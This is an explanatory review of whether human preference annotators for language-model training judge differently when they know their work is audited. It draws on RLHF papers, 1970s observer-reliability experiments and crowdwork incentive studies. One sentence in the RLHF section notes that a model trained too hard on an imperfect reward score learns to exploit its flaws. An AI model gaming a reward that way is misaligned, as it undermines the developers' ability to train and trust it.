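# Do human preference annotators change their judgments when they know they are audited?

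## How preference annotators are checked, and what a check can change

Companies that build language models pay preference annotators (papers also call them labelers, raters or contractors) to read a prompt and two or more candidate answers and say which answer is best. The company uses tens of thousands of these choices to adjust the model. Most prompts have no answer sheet, so the company cannot simply mark the work and runs audits instead. An audit is any procedure that compares an annotator's work with a standard, and a check is a single comparison of this kind. The standard may be an answer the company fixed beforehand, another annotator's answer, or an expert's verdict.

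Annotators often know about these audits or can guess that they happen. This could make them read more carefully, but it could also lead them to pick whatever they think the checker would pick, or to work well only on items they expect to be checked. Each of these effects would change the data differently.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these comparisons to train language models. Its best-known description is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers and trained the models in three steps. First, labelers wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate about 13,000 such examples. Next, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts.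 A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36 comparisons. OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single number to predict which answers people would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. A penalty kept it close to the version from the first step, because a model trained too hard to raise an imperfect score learns to exploit the imperfections.

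The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. Then the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The predicted split of choices depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of 1 means 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over all pairs, where y_w is the answer the annotator chose and y_l is the other one. If annotators pick one answer over another 65% of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62.

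This formula has no term for the annotator, so it gives a choice made after two seconds of skimming the same weight as one made after ten minutes with a search engine, and an honest opinion the same weight as a guess at what a reviewer wants. Some developers now use direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. This method has the same problem, and Zhao (2026) points out in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a university lecture, that it also leaves no reward model to inspect for biases.

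### The checks in use

Companies disclose only part of how they check preference work. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on RLHF, Lambert calls data collection the most opaque part of training a modern model after the initial phase, and says that labs normally keep their labelling instructions private. The documented cases come mostly from teams that release datasets and benchmarks, and from OpenAI papers published from 2019 to 2022. These cases may not be typical of what the largest developers do today.

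An entry test decides who may join a project, and it can also teach annotators what the researchers prefer. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts and gave new labelers a paid training round on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, the labelers immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers.

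For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened candidate labelers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking answers, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement. They also wanted an average score of 6 out of 7 for written answers to sensitive prompts. They then hired a second group from the same vendors without screening. The unscreened labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, and the screened ones 72.6%. These figures don't support the assumption that an entry test produces a more uniform workforce, though the comparison was not an experiment on screening, and the test was meant to select for sensitivity to harmful content more than consistency.

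Once the work has started, the classic check is the gold question, an item whose answer the requester has already fixed, mixed in with ordinary items to test the annotator. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the earliest of the OpenAI papers, relied on this check. The vendor, Scale AI, handled quality control. It had workers answer test questions, discarded the data of poor performers, and sometimes compared labels with a small gold set from the researchers. The researchers later estimated that a labeler's choice matched a researcher's 44% of the time on the sentiment task and 38% on Reddit summaries. Labelers were picking the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25%. This agreement is low for data that had passed an audit, and could reflect hasty work or honest differences of taste.

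Gold questions work best when annotators cannot spot them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using questions that have a nearly certain answer and the same format as the rest. They tested this on the survey platform Prolific with 90 people, each of whom judged nine pairs of answers for safety, including two gold pairs. They told everyone in the task description that a bonus depended on passing an attention check and that the check looked like the other questions. Because everyone knew about the audit, the experiment cannot show how that knowledge affected their judgments. Measuring that effect would require an experiment that varies what annotators are told about the check.

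An attention check is cruder and tests only whether the person is reading. Some checks are items that contain an instruction to pick a particular label. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), where people labelled posts about well-being, each bundle of 30 posts held three such items, and the team dropped the annotations of anyone who failed two. Other teams hide the check in the content. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. The dataset's annotators first had to pass a training phase of ten conversations, in which 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests. In one test, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, and only one response was an essay, while the others concerned a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Anyone who failed two tests was removed, and a queue of 500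 annotators could not start the real work until together they had passed at least 85% of their tests.

A test like the cruise one catches people who click at random, but it is weak evidence of whether someone who does read will weigh two decent essays against each other.

Double labelling means giving the same item to several people and comparing their choices. The resulting agreement score is the share of an annotator's answers that match those of a reviewer, a fixed answer or other annotators. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, most comparisons went to only one person, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool. Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. The researchers showed labelers their disagreements to help them improve, and fired the lowest performers.

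Recent datasets rely much more on double labelling. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better. The team kept the three closest judgments for each pair and discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points. The remaining judgments had a weighted kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, with a maximum of 1). The team acknowledges that the filtering helped produce this high figure.

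Correcting for chance can substantially lower an agreement score. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark on whether models follow instructions, two annotators judged each response, a third person made spot checks, and the annotators received regular feedback. Initial agreement was 92%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.67. These figures imply that two people who ignored the responses but said "yes" and "no" at the annotators' usual rates would have agreed about 76% of the time.

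Some teams use double labelling to make annotators' judgments more consistent. *Cheems* (2025), a set of resources for Chinese reward models, used 29 professional annotators and required two of them, working independently, to reach 90% agreement. They discussed disagreements and resolved them using the written guidelines "rather than personal judgment". Hard cases went to the data teams and then to the algorithm developers.

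In expert review, a senior person inspects a sample of finished work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the industry's main method of quality control at present. The reviewer can check the annotator's choice or the reasons for it. The Community Alignment team checked the reasons by having annotators explain their preferences in writing and trained auditors grade the explanations as high, medium or low quality. During the main collection, 28% of annotations required an explanation, and an annotator could lose the job after two or more poor ones. Annotators may also be able to reply to a review. When OpenAI had labelers judge summaries of books, a second labeler often gave the first detailed feedback, and the first could answer it (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021).

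The remaining kind of check records annotators' behaviour and does not examine their answers. The Reddit summary project admitted labelers partly on their speed. The InstructGPT labelling screen showed labelers a running "Total time" counter. Since about 2023, the main worry has been annotators who use a chatbot to do the work. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* documents software that blocked known browser agents and flagged participants for selecting and copying text, along with a plain instruction not to use AI. Wang and colleagues mention that both of their vendors took measures against the use of language models, but give no details. None of these preference projects describes keystroke logging, so it is hard to say whether it is common in preference annotation.

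The published descriptions give more detail about what the teams did than about what the annotators knew. A check is overt if the annotator knows about it while doing the work, and covert if not. The training round for the Reddit summaries was overt. Its feedback made some of its items visible gold, meaning gold questions that a company tells annotators about, usually with feedback on the answer. On Prolific, all 90 people knew that a check was coming. For 45 of them, the gold questions looked like the rest, so they could not tell where the check was. For the other 45, the gold questions were labeled as attention checks and included the response to select. The Community Alignment paper reprints its instructions to annotators in full. Annotators were asked for personal opinions, honesty and patience. The instructions do not mention attention tests or auditors, though a person who has to justify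 one choice in four will probably suspect that someone reads the justifications. For most of the other projects, the published account does not make clear whether annotators knew about the checks.

### Four things an audit can change

Suppose that a company introduces an audit and the labels come out different. Any of four things may have happened.

Audited annotators may work with more or less care, which is an effort effect. Those who take more care read both answers to the end, look up claims and run the code. People tend to assume that audits make annotators more careful, and an audit of answers may well do so, but an audit of speed gives them a reason to skim.

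Annotators who know they are checked may also make a criterion shift, which is a change in the standard they apply, towards what they think the checker wants. Even careful, honest annotators can do this. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and about 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The discussed cases were not a random sample, so the increase overstates the effect of discussion. But the researchers had set the task themselves and were presumably careful both times, so much of the gain must come from their adopting a common view.

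Two other cases suggest the same. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark with images, the team rewrote the instructions between pilot rounds with expert annotators. The rate at which annotators did not contradict each other on comparisons rose from 0.63 to 0.75. Clearer instructions may have removed misunderstandings as well as differences in standards, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed. Wang and colleagues noticed that annotators from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, while those from the other vendor, Translated, gave ratings closer to the middle of the scale. They suspect that Scale AI explicitly or implicitly trained its annotators to judge more strongly, but they also suggest that Translated's annotators may have had easier prompts, whose answers differed less in quality.

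Whether a criterion shift is a defect depends on what the company wanted from its annotators. The Cheems team wanted its guidelines applied, so an annotator who set aside personal taste to follow them was doing the job. The Community Alignment team wanted the variety of human opinion and told annotators, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Annotators who set aside their own preferences in that project would defeat its purpose. The instruction can't guarantee that they won't, because they still have to write explanations that someone at the company will grade.

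An audit can also change which items annotators judge carefully. Liu, Cai and colleagues warn that annotators who can tell gold questions from ordinary ones may put effort into the gold questions and little into the rest. Total effort might even fall while the test results improve. So it matters whether annotators know only that checks exist or also which items are checks. Annotators who can't identify the checks have to be careful on every item or risk failing one.

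The last possibility is that checks improve the average only because the company removes the annotators who fail them. If half of a workforce treats 90% of items properly and the other half only 50%, the average is 70%. Dismissing the second half raises it to 90%, even though everyone who remains works as before. The Community Alignment team removed more than 350 people for failing several checks, in a project where 3,603 took part in the preference collection. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA's previous dataset, the vendor deleted the work of annotators whom it judged "untrusted" or who kept disagreeing with others. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, dismissed anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks and had other people redo the work. Accuracy on the checks in its final dataset was over 97%, but one would expect a high figure after these dismissals whether or not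 the checks made anyone more attentive.

A check can change how much effort annotators make, what criterion they apply and where they take care. Selection changes who does the judging, so it confounds any test of whether people judge differently when they know of an audit. Studies can avoid this by following the same people over time, or by comparing randomly assigned groups and keeping everyone's data, including that of the people who failed. Selection may still be useful, though not always. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not improve their reward model.

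### A small model of a checked annotator

Liu, Wang and colleagues use a simple model of annotation that makes these differences easier to see. On each item the annotator either judges properly or answers at random. The probability of judging properly is the commitment level, θ. For a pair of answers, let p be the considered preference, the probability that a proper judgment favours Answer 1. If the label 1 stands for a choice of Answer 1, then

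$$P(\text{label} = 1) = \theta p + \frac{1-\theta}{2}$$

When θ = 1 the labels follow considered preference exactly, and when θ = 0 they are coin flips. The formula is easier to use as P − ½ = θ(p − ½), which shows that low commitment pulls every choice towards an even split.

In a hypothetical pair, a user asks how to descale a coffee machine with vinegar. Answer 1 gives the steps. Answer 2 gives the same steps and adds a paragraph of warnings. Of annotators who read both properly, 80% prefer Answer 1, so p = 0.8. The annotators are tired, and θ is 0.5. The company then announces that a reviewer will check the work, and annotators hear that this reviewer prefers cautious answers. In this example, the reviewer does choose Answer 2 every time.

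| What happens | θ | p | Share choosing Answer 1 | Agreement with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 0.5 | 0.8 | 65% | 35% |
| Effort effect only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 77% | 23% |
| Criterion shift only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 40% | 60% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.3 | 32% | 68% |

An effort effect moves the share further from 50% but cannot move it to the other side, because θ only stretches or shrinks that distance. A criterion shift can reverse the majority, and it does so here without any increase in effort.

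The last column shows a problem with audits that rely on agreement scores. The annotators who became more careful, and reported their own view more faithfully, lost twelve points, while those who stayed as careless as before but adopted the reviewer's taste gained twenty-five. In the general rule given by Liu, Wang and colleagues, an annotator and the expert agree with probability ½ + 2θ(p − ½)(q − ½), where q is the probability that the expert picks Answer 1. Because the rule multiplies effort by shared taste, a better score can come from either, and extra effort lowers the score on any pair where the annotator's considered opinion and the expert lean opposite ways.

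The share choosing Answer 1 on a single pair can't distinguish more effort from a change in taste when both would move it in the same direction. If the reviewer had preferred Answer 1, a rise from 65% to 70% could mean that effort raised θ from 0.5 to 0.67 or that a change in taste raised p from 0.8 to 0.9. More pairs help separate the two, because an effort effect that raises θ from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the share's distance from 50% by 1.8 on every pair, while a taste for warnings should change the share only where one answer has more warnings than the other. Showing people the same pair twice also helps, since annotators who put in more effort should repeat their earlier choice more often, while those who have only adopted a new standard need not.

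The model can also describe annotators who are careful only on the checks, if gold questions are given their own commitment level θ. On a two-answer gold question that every careful reader gets right, the expected accuracy is (1 + θ)/2. An annotator who recognises the gold questions and answers them with θ = 0.95 will score 97.5% on average, but may be guessing at random on half of the other questions.

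The weak point is the coin flip, because hurried people do not choose at random. Zhao lists tired raters who default to the first option and raters who lean towards longer answers as known failures of preference data. Suppose that annotators who skim the coffee-machine pair pick the longer Answer 2 nine times in ten. The share choosing Answer 1 is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%, at θ = 0.5, and 73% at θ = 0.9. The majority switches from Answer 2 to Answer 1 although no annotator's standard has changed. So before a company interprets a reversal as a criterion shift, it needs to know how its annotators choose when they skim. It could, for instance, check whether their fastest choices favour the longer answer or the one on the left.

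## Comparing raters' work when they know it is checked and when they do not

In the 1970s a few psychologists tested directly whether people judge differently when they know their work is being checked. Their subjects were observers, mostly students, who watched children and recorded what they did in a fixed code. Research on behaviour therapy depended on such records. If a researcher claimed that praise kept a disruptive pupil seated, the evidence was an observer's count of how often the pupil got up.

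Because observers made mistakes, researchers had two people code the same child and reported how often they agreed. But a second observer costs money, so most of the data came from people working alone. *Effects of Instructional Set and Experimenter Influence On Observer Reliability* (Taplin and Reid, 1973) describes two ways projects saved money. Some tested observers at the end of training and never again. Others sent in a second observer now and then, usually without hiding it. Either way, the published agreement score came from work the observers knew was being checked, and readers had to assume that the rest was as good. A company makes the same assumption when it vouches for a preference dataset based on overt checks.

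### When observers believed the checks had ended

The first of these experiments was Reid's *Reliability Assessment of Observation Data* (1970). Reid measured observers' accuracy while they knew they were being checked, and again when they thought nobody could check them. Every observer was less accurate the second time. Taplin and Reid put the average fall at 25 percentage points between the end of training and the first day of covert checks. The observers used a complicated code with 33 categories, and half of them had trained for six hours or less.

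Reid and Barbara DeMaster then repeated the test in a preschool. *The Efficacy of the Spot-Check Procedure in Maintaining the Reliability of Data* (Reid and DeMaster, 1972) describes two pilot studies. In the first, two student assistants watched 15 children at free play. They kept a running record of each child's behaviour, using 21 categories such as hugging, crying and yelling, and 12 more for how others reacted to the child. They trained for three weeks, until they had agreed on 80% of entries for three days in a row. Reid and DeMaster then told them that they would now be watching different children and should be very careful because nobody would be able to assess their accuracy.

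Both raters were scheduled to watch the same child for the last three five-minute periods of each day. They agreed on 82% of entries on the last day of training, but on only 27% on the first day of covert checks. Over the following nine days, agreement stayed between 23% and 42%.

That result is the most dramatic in this literature, but it comes from two participants. Taplin and Reid studied 18 observers, all women students at the University of Wisconsin, and varied what they told the observers about checks on their work. The observers coded a videotape of three mothers and their four children in a living room, one five-minute segment a day for twelve days, at $1.50 an hour. Two graduate students had prepared an answer key by coding each segment separately and replaying the tape wherever they disagreed. For the first four or five days, the experimenter stopped the tape at difficult passages,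 explained them, and told each observer how well her coding matched the key. Training ended when she had averaged at least 70% on two consecutive days.

Six of the observers understood that nobody would check their work after training. Another six expected occasional checks, which the experimenter would announce on the day. The last six heard that the experimenter would check a random 20% of their sheets after the project. Research on factory quality control suggested that people work better when a manager might look at any moment, so Taplin and Reid expected the random check to reduce or even prevent the fall.

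Average agreement with the key fell from 81% on the last day of training to 65% on the first day of real coding, and it fell in all three groups, including the one told about random checks. The groups' overall averages did not differ significantly, but with six people in each, only a large difference would have shown up. Differences as big as those observed would occur by chance about one time in eight. The random check was also mild, since it lay in the future and the instructions attached no bonus or penalty to it. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that random checks are useless, but it is better evidence that something besides the end of overt checks lowered agreement, because the six observers who knew that any sheet might be checked still got worse.

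### Days with an announced check

Taplin and Reid's spot-check group gives a cleaner comparison. On the third and sixth days of real coding, the experimenter told these six observers that the day's work would count as a check, and had them mark every sheet as a check. Their agreement with the key rose on both days and dropped back afterwards, and the difference from the neighbouring days was statistically significant. The other two groups saw the film in the same order and showed no such rise, so easier film on those days probably doesn't explain it.

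The statistical evidence for the rise is weaker than this suggests. Taplin and Reid had predicted the rise and used a one-directional test for it. Their broader test, of whether agreement changed differently over the days in the three groups, showed no significant difference.

Reid and DeMaster had seen the same pattern in their second pilot study, with two pairs of observers in the preschool. They trained the pairs to 70% agreement, urged them to keep up their standards, and promised to tell them whenever they were being checked. Two of the eleven sessions had announced checks. The pairs agreed on 76% and 72% of entries on those days, and on 57% to 66% on days with covert checks. If Reid and DeMaster had reported only the announced checks, as was usual, they would have overstated agreement in the remaining data by 8 to 17 points.

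The observers in the same study learned by accident that covert checks exist. All four were taking a psychology course, and on the seventh day of covert checks the lecture covered Reid's 1970 experiment at length, including the deception. DeMaster, the teaching assistant, noticed that the four looked quite surprised. When they came in to observe later that day, their agreement was close to the training standard, but by the next day it had dropped again. Reid and DeMaster concluded that even suspecting the deception was not enough to keep observers at the standard. The drop could also mean that a warning wears off quickly when nothing follows it, since the four heard nothing further about checks on their own work. Four people and one lecture are too little evidence to choose between these readings.

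The recovery on announced days rules out one explanation of the earlier fall, that the observers had simply failed to learn the code. They could still apply it when they knew their work was being checked.

### Two assessors with different rules

Greater effort could explain all the results so far. Observers who expect a check may watch the children more closely, miss less, and so agree better with the key or with each other. In *Measuring the Reliability of Observational Data*, Romanczyk, Kent and colleagues (1973) designed an experiment that could also detect a shift in the observers' criteria.

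Two assessors coded the same children at the same time as the observers, each with a different version of the standard code. The assessors deliberately scored four of the nine categories differently from each other (Wildman, 1977, *The Effect of Bias Instructions on the Judgments and Interobserver Agreements*). During overt checks, the observers knew that one particular assessor would measure their reliability, but not that the other would too. During covert checks, they did not know that either assessor was measuring it.

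The observers consistently agreed more with the assessor they knew about. According to Wildman, they changed how they recorded the four disputed categories to fit that assessor's definitions.

More effort could not have produced this result. Suppose assessor A counts a whisper as talking out of turn and assessor B does not. An observer who agrees with one assessor about a whisper must disagree with the other, so her two agreement scores on whispers add up to 100%. The table below applies the previous section's model of a checked annotator to a made-up case. An observer who pays attention and follows her own judgment records the whisper 60% of the time, and the check has raised her commitment level θ to 0.9. The two columns on the right show the results if she also adopts the rule of the assessor she expects, recording 90% of whispers when she expects A and 20% when she expects B.

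| Assessor she expects | Effort only: agrees with A | Effort only: agrees with B | With criterion shift: agrees with A | With criterion shift: agrees with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 59% | 41% | 86% | 14% |
| B | 59% | 41% | 23% | 77% |

If the check only makes the observer more careful, she agrees more with A whichever assessor she expects. That helps the expected assessor when it is A and hurts by the same amount when it is B, so the effects cancel on average. If she still agrees more, on average, with the assessor she expects, she must have changed her standard. This argument does not depend on the model's coin flip. If inattentive observers always leave whispers out, that favours B whichever assessor they expect.

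This is the best evidence from the period that people shift their judgments towards a checker's. An observer might do this without meaning to flatter the checker, because she could reasonably think that the person who measures her reliability has the authoritative version of the code, and that she is following the rules by matching it. She can only do so if she knows the checker's version, so an annotator who has no idea what a reviewer likes can't adjust to it in this way.

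The results of the covert phase look more like a loss of effort. Agreement with both assessors was substantially lower than in the overt phase. Taplin and Reid, who knew the study from a 1971 conference paper, say that the fall was even greater than Reid's 25 points, although these observers had at least three months of training and experience and used a code with only nine categories. The observers also recorded less disruptive behaviour than either assessor did. This is what one would expect if they had stopped watching closely, because they would miss some misbehaviour. Alternatively, the observers may have become stricter about what to call disruptive.

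Wildman separates these two possibilities with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, such as a tone in noise. The theory describes an observer by her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell a signal from noise, and her bias, which is how much evidence she wants before she reports a signal. Sensitivity tends to stay fairly stable, but a new instruction can change bias immediately. In Wildman's experiment, untrained people judged slides of a girl posed with her head turned, first under standard instructions. Some were then told to be stricter or more lenient, and these brief instructions changed how often they reported the behaviour.

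Wildman told the people who had started out generous to be strict, and those who had started out stingy to be lenient. The two groups' totals moved closer together, but the number of slides on which they gave the same answer did not change. This is awkward for anyone who relies on agreement, because the instructions had taught people to report similar amounts without getting them to see the same things.

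### What else lowered agreement after training

The fall at the end of training has several possible causes, and the experiments of Reid, DeMaster and Taplin cannot separate them.

The most obvious confound is feedback. When observers stopped expecting checks, they also stopped hearing their scores and discussing difficult cases. DeMaster, Reid and Twentyman (1977), in *The Effects of Feedback on Observer Reliability*, varied the feedback that pairs of observers received. Pairs that learned how well they agreed with each other and with an answer key kept improving on both measures, while pairs that received no feedback got worse on both. It is hard to say how much of that decline is due to forgetting and how much to motivation, since an observer who hears her score every day is also reminded that somebody is checking. Still, a drop after training can't be attributed only to what observers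 knew about the audit.

A third set of pairs in that experiment were told only how well the two partners agreed. Their agreement with each other rose while their agreement with the answer key fell, apparently because each pair was developing its own version of the code. A project that tracked only agreement between annotators would have counted this as an improvement.

The material may also have become harder. Taplin and Reid scored the complexity of each film segment by dividing the number of different code items by the total number of entries. The correlation between complexity and agreement was −0.52, which corresponds to about a quarter of the variation in agreement. A field study by Skindrud, which they cite, similarly found higher agreement where the same interactions kept repeating. Taplin and Reid showed the segments in the order of filming, so a difficult stretch just after training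 would have looked like a loss of care. In preference data, the effect of a batch of harder prompts could likewise be mistaken for carelessness by annotators.

Regression to the mean should also produce some decline. Observers finished training as soon as they had two or three good days in a row. Some of those days were good partly by luck, so the next day's average should be somewhat lower even if nothing else changed.

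None of these factors would easily explain a fall from 82% to 27% on its own, but together they mean that the size of the fall at the end of training can't be used to estimate the effect of knowing about a check. The rise on announced days is better evidence, because training was over by then, the observers received no scores on checked or unchecked days, and the same people produced both sets of figures. The comparison between the two assessors is stronger still, because both agreement scores come from the same observer's sheet for the same children, so feedback, difficult material and luck affect both scores alike.

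Taplin and Reid also found an effect they had not predicted. A professor trained a third of their observers and two graduate students trained the rest, and the professor's observers did worse both during training and afterwards. This professor had run the original study of observer decline, and Taplin and Reid wonder whether the observers had somehow picked up the expectation of a decline. With only one professor in the experiment, the cause could just as well be something else about the person or their teaching. Still, if two teams of annotators have different managers as well as different audits, the managers may account for some of the difference in their work.

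### Replications with overt and covert checks mixed together

A better design would finish training first and then mix overt and covert checks in random order. Wildman had done this in an earlier master's thesis, *A Comparison of Two Training Procedures for Maintaining Inter-Rater Reliability*, which became a 1975 article with Erickson and Kent. Sixteen students in child development courses worked in pairs, for course credit, coding disruptive behaviour in videotapes of a nursery school. After seven hours of training, they coded in sessions of four ten-minute blocks. Wildman compared each observer with her own partner in two blocks and with someone from another pair in the other two. The observers knew about only one check of each kind, and the order was random.

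Agreement was 68.4% under overt checks and 63.8% under covert ones. This 4.6-point difference was statistically significant, but far smaller than the falls of 16, 25 and 55 points in the experiments where the overt checks stopped at the end of training. The passage of time can't explain it, because agreement in this study rose from the first sessions to the last, which Wildman suspects happened because the students were still learning the code. Weak incentives may have kept the difference small, as may the ten-minute blocks, which left little time to slacken. If any estimate from this literature should be applied to other work, it is probably this one, with a wide margin of error.

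Agreement depended more on who the observer's partner was than on whether the observer knew about the check. Observers agreed with their own partner 70.4% of the time and with people from other pairs 61.7% of the time, even though everyone in a training group had discussed the code together. The increase in agreement under overt checks, compared with covert ones, also looked larger between partners than between people from different pairs. That would fit observers shifting their criteria towards those of a familiar colleague, but the difference was not statistically significant.

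A graduate student had trained four of the pairs, and the other four had worked out the code for themselves. Both groups reached an agreement score of 66.1%, but the pairs the student had trained recorded significantly more disruptive behaviour from the same tapes. An auditor who looked only at agreement would have missed this effect of training.

Kent, Kanowitz and colleagues (1977), in *Observer Reliability as a Function of Circumstances of Assessment*, also found that agreement was higher when observers knew about the check, and higher within a group than between groups. Agreement was also higher when no supervisor was present, which is odd if supervision makes people careful. A likelier explanation is that unsupervised observers glanced at each other's sheets or settled doubtful cases together, which would raise their agreement without making the record more accurate. An overt check can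 therefore inflate agreement through copying and consultation, as well as through greater care and a shift of standard.

*Coding of Interactions*, a later study at the University of Oregon, found no such difference. Eight people received 150 hours of training in coding children's interactions with automated recording equipment, then met the project director every week to discuss unusual cases and get feedback. Their agreement was high when they knew they were being checked, and it did not decline when they were checked covertly. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the training, the equipment or the meetings kept agreement high, but it does show that a decline is not inevitable. The result is also what one would expect if the end of feedback caused much of the decline in earlier studies, since these coders continued to receive it.

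Skindrud (1973), in *Field Evaluation of Observer Bias under Covert and Overt Monitoring*, looked at what observers recorded, while most of the other studies looked at how well observers agreed. Seven women coded family life in people's homes, and only five of them knew which families were in therapy and whether treatment had begun. Skindrud found no sign that these five biased their records in favour of the therapy, under overt or covert checks. During overt checks they did report more deviant behaviour than the other two, but for every kind of family, perhaps because knowing what the study was about had made them alert to problem behaviour. With only five observers in one group and two in the other, the difference could easily have other explanations, including individual differences between the observers.

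### The Hawthorne effect

People often describe results like these as examples of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people behave differently because someone is observing them. The name comes from the Hawthorne Works, a factory near Chicago where Western Electric studied its workers in the 1920s and 1930s. In the textbook story, output rose whenever the researchers brightened or dimmed the lighting, because the workers responded to the attention.

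Levitt and List (2011), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the data from the lighting experiments, which many people had believed lost. They did not find the remarkable pattern described in textbooks, but they did find subtler hints that workers had reacted to being in an experiment.

In a more recent review, *Systematic Review of the Hawthorne Effect*, McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014) collected 19 studies that had set out to measure the effect, most of them in health research. They concluded that taking part in research can change the behaviour under study, but that little is known for certain about when this happens, how, or by how much. They also recommended dropping the idea of a single Hawthorne effect and studying the separate mechanisms. The observer experiments support that advice, because observers can react to a check by watching more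 closely or by adopting the assessor's definition of talking out of turn. A project that wants the first reaction may have good reason to avoid the second.

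## Deciding whether to announce checks and whether to pay on the results

A company that audits its annotators can keep the checks secret or announce them in the instructions, and if it announces them, it can also tie pay to the results. The best guide would be an experiment that told a random half of a company's preference annotators about the checks, told the other half nothing, and kept everyone's data. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published one. In the Prolific experiment by Liu, Cai and colleagues, all 90 participants knew about the attention check, and the two groups differed only in whether they could recognise it.

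An experiment that told only half the annotators about the checks would be hard to score. Liu, Cai and colleagues name two obstacles to measuring the quality of preference data: annotators hold different views and have no answer key, and the link between good annotation and a good model is unclear. If the two halves chose differently, a researcher would still need a way to tell which had done better.

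The missing experiment matters because preference labels seem easy to change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from situational cues. An announced check could well be such a cue. In two RLHF datasets, they found that excluding the annotators with the most inconsistent answers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This is a selection effect, so it can't show how an audit changes anyone's judgment, but it suggests that a modest change in how annotators work could change the harm ratings.

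Studies of people who make decisions with AI advice offer little help here. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 of them and found that researchers mostly set pay by rule of thumb, without explaining the amount, and that some did not describe the pay at all. The useful experiments come from crowdwork, where requesters pay strangers small sums for short online jobs.

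### Telling workers that someone will review their answers

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, tested the effect of an announcement alone. They hired workers in an online labour market for content analysis, which involves examining material and answering questions about it. The task was completed by 2,055 workers, either in a control group or under one of fourteen social or financial treatments. The control group scored 2.08 out of 5 on average. Workers who were told that someone would review their answers scored 0.05 lower, with a standard error of 0.13.

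The announcement had no detectable effect, but the experiment doesn't rule out a small one. The estimated effect was −0.05 points with a standard error of 0.13, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to +0.20, or from about 15% below the control group's score to about 10% above it. The interval just excludes a gain of 0.23 points, which is the equivalent on this scale of the 4.6 percentage points that separated overt from covert checks in Wildman's experiment. That comparison is rough, since Wildman measured agreement between observers.

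A penalty for disagreeing with the majority added 0.46, well outside the range for the announcement. If the penalty's standard error was also about 0.13, its effect was three and a half standard errors from zero. That is hard to explain by chance, even though with fourteen treatments there is about an even chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level by luck. The questions in this task had better and worse answers, so workers who tried to match the majority had a reason to look for the better one. On a question of taste, the same penalty would reward workers for guessing what most people like.

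The announcement may have done so little because workers didn't believe it. Adding the warning to a job is free, while reading thousands of answers costs money, and a worker who has seen many such warnings go unenforced has good reason to ignore the next. Knowing that a random fifth of their sheets would be checked later didn't help Taplin and Reid's observers either. A stated penalty is more specific, because the worker knows what will happen and how much money is at stake.

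The other possibility is that workers believed the announcement but had already assumed as much. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, a requester can reject poor work, which leaves the worker with no pay and a lower approval rating. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) tested how much this threat matters. In the study, 1,000 workers proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 spelling mistakes that the researchers had inserted. Half of the workers were guaranteed payment if they found at least one mistake, and the first mistake came within the first few lines. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes on average. Workers without the guarantee seem to have expected their work to be checked, even though nobody had told them it would be.

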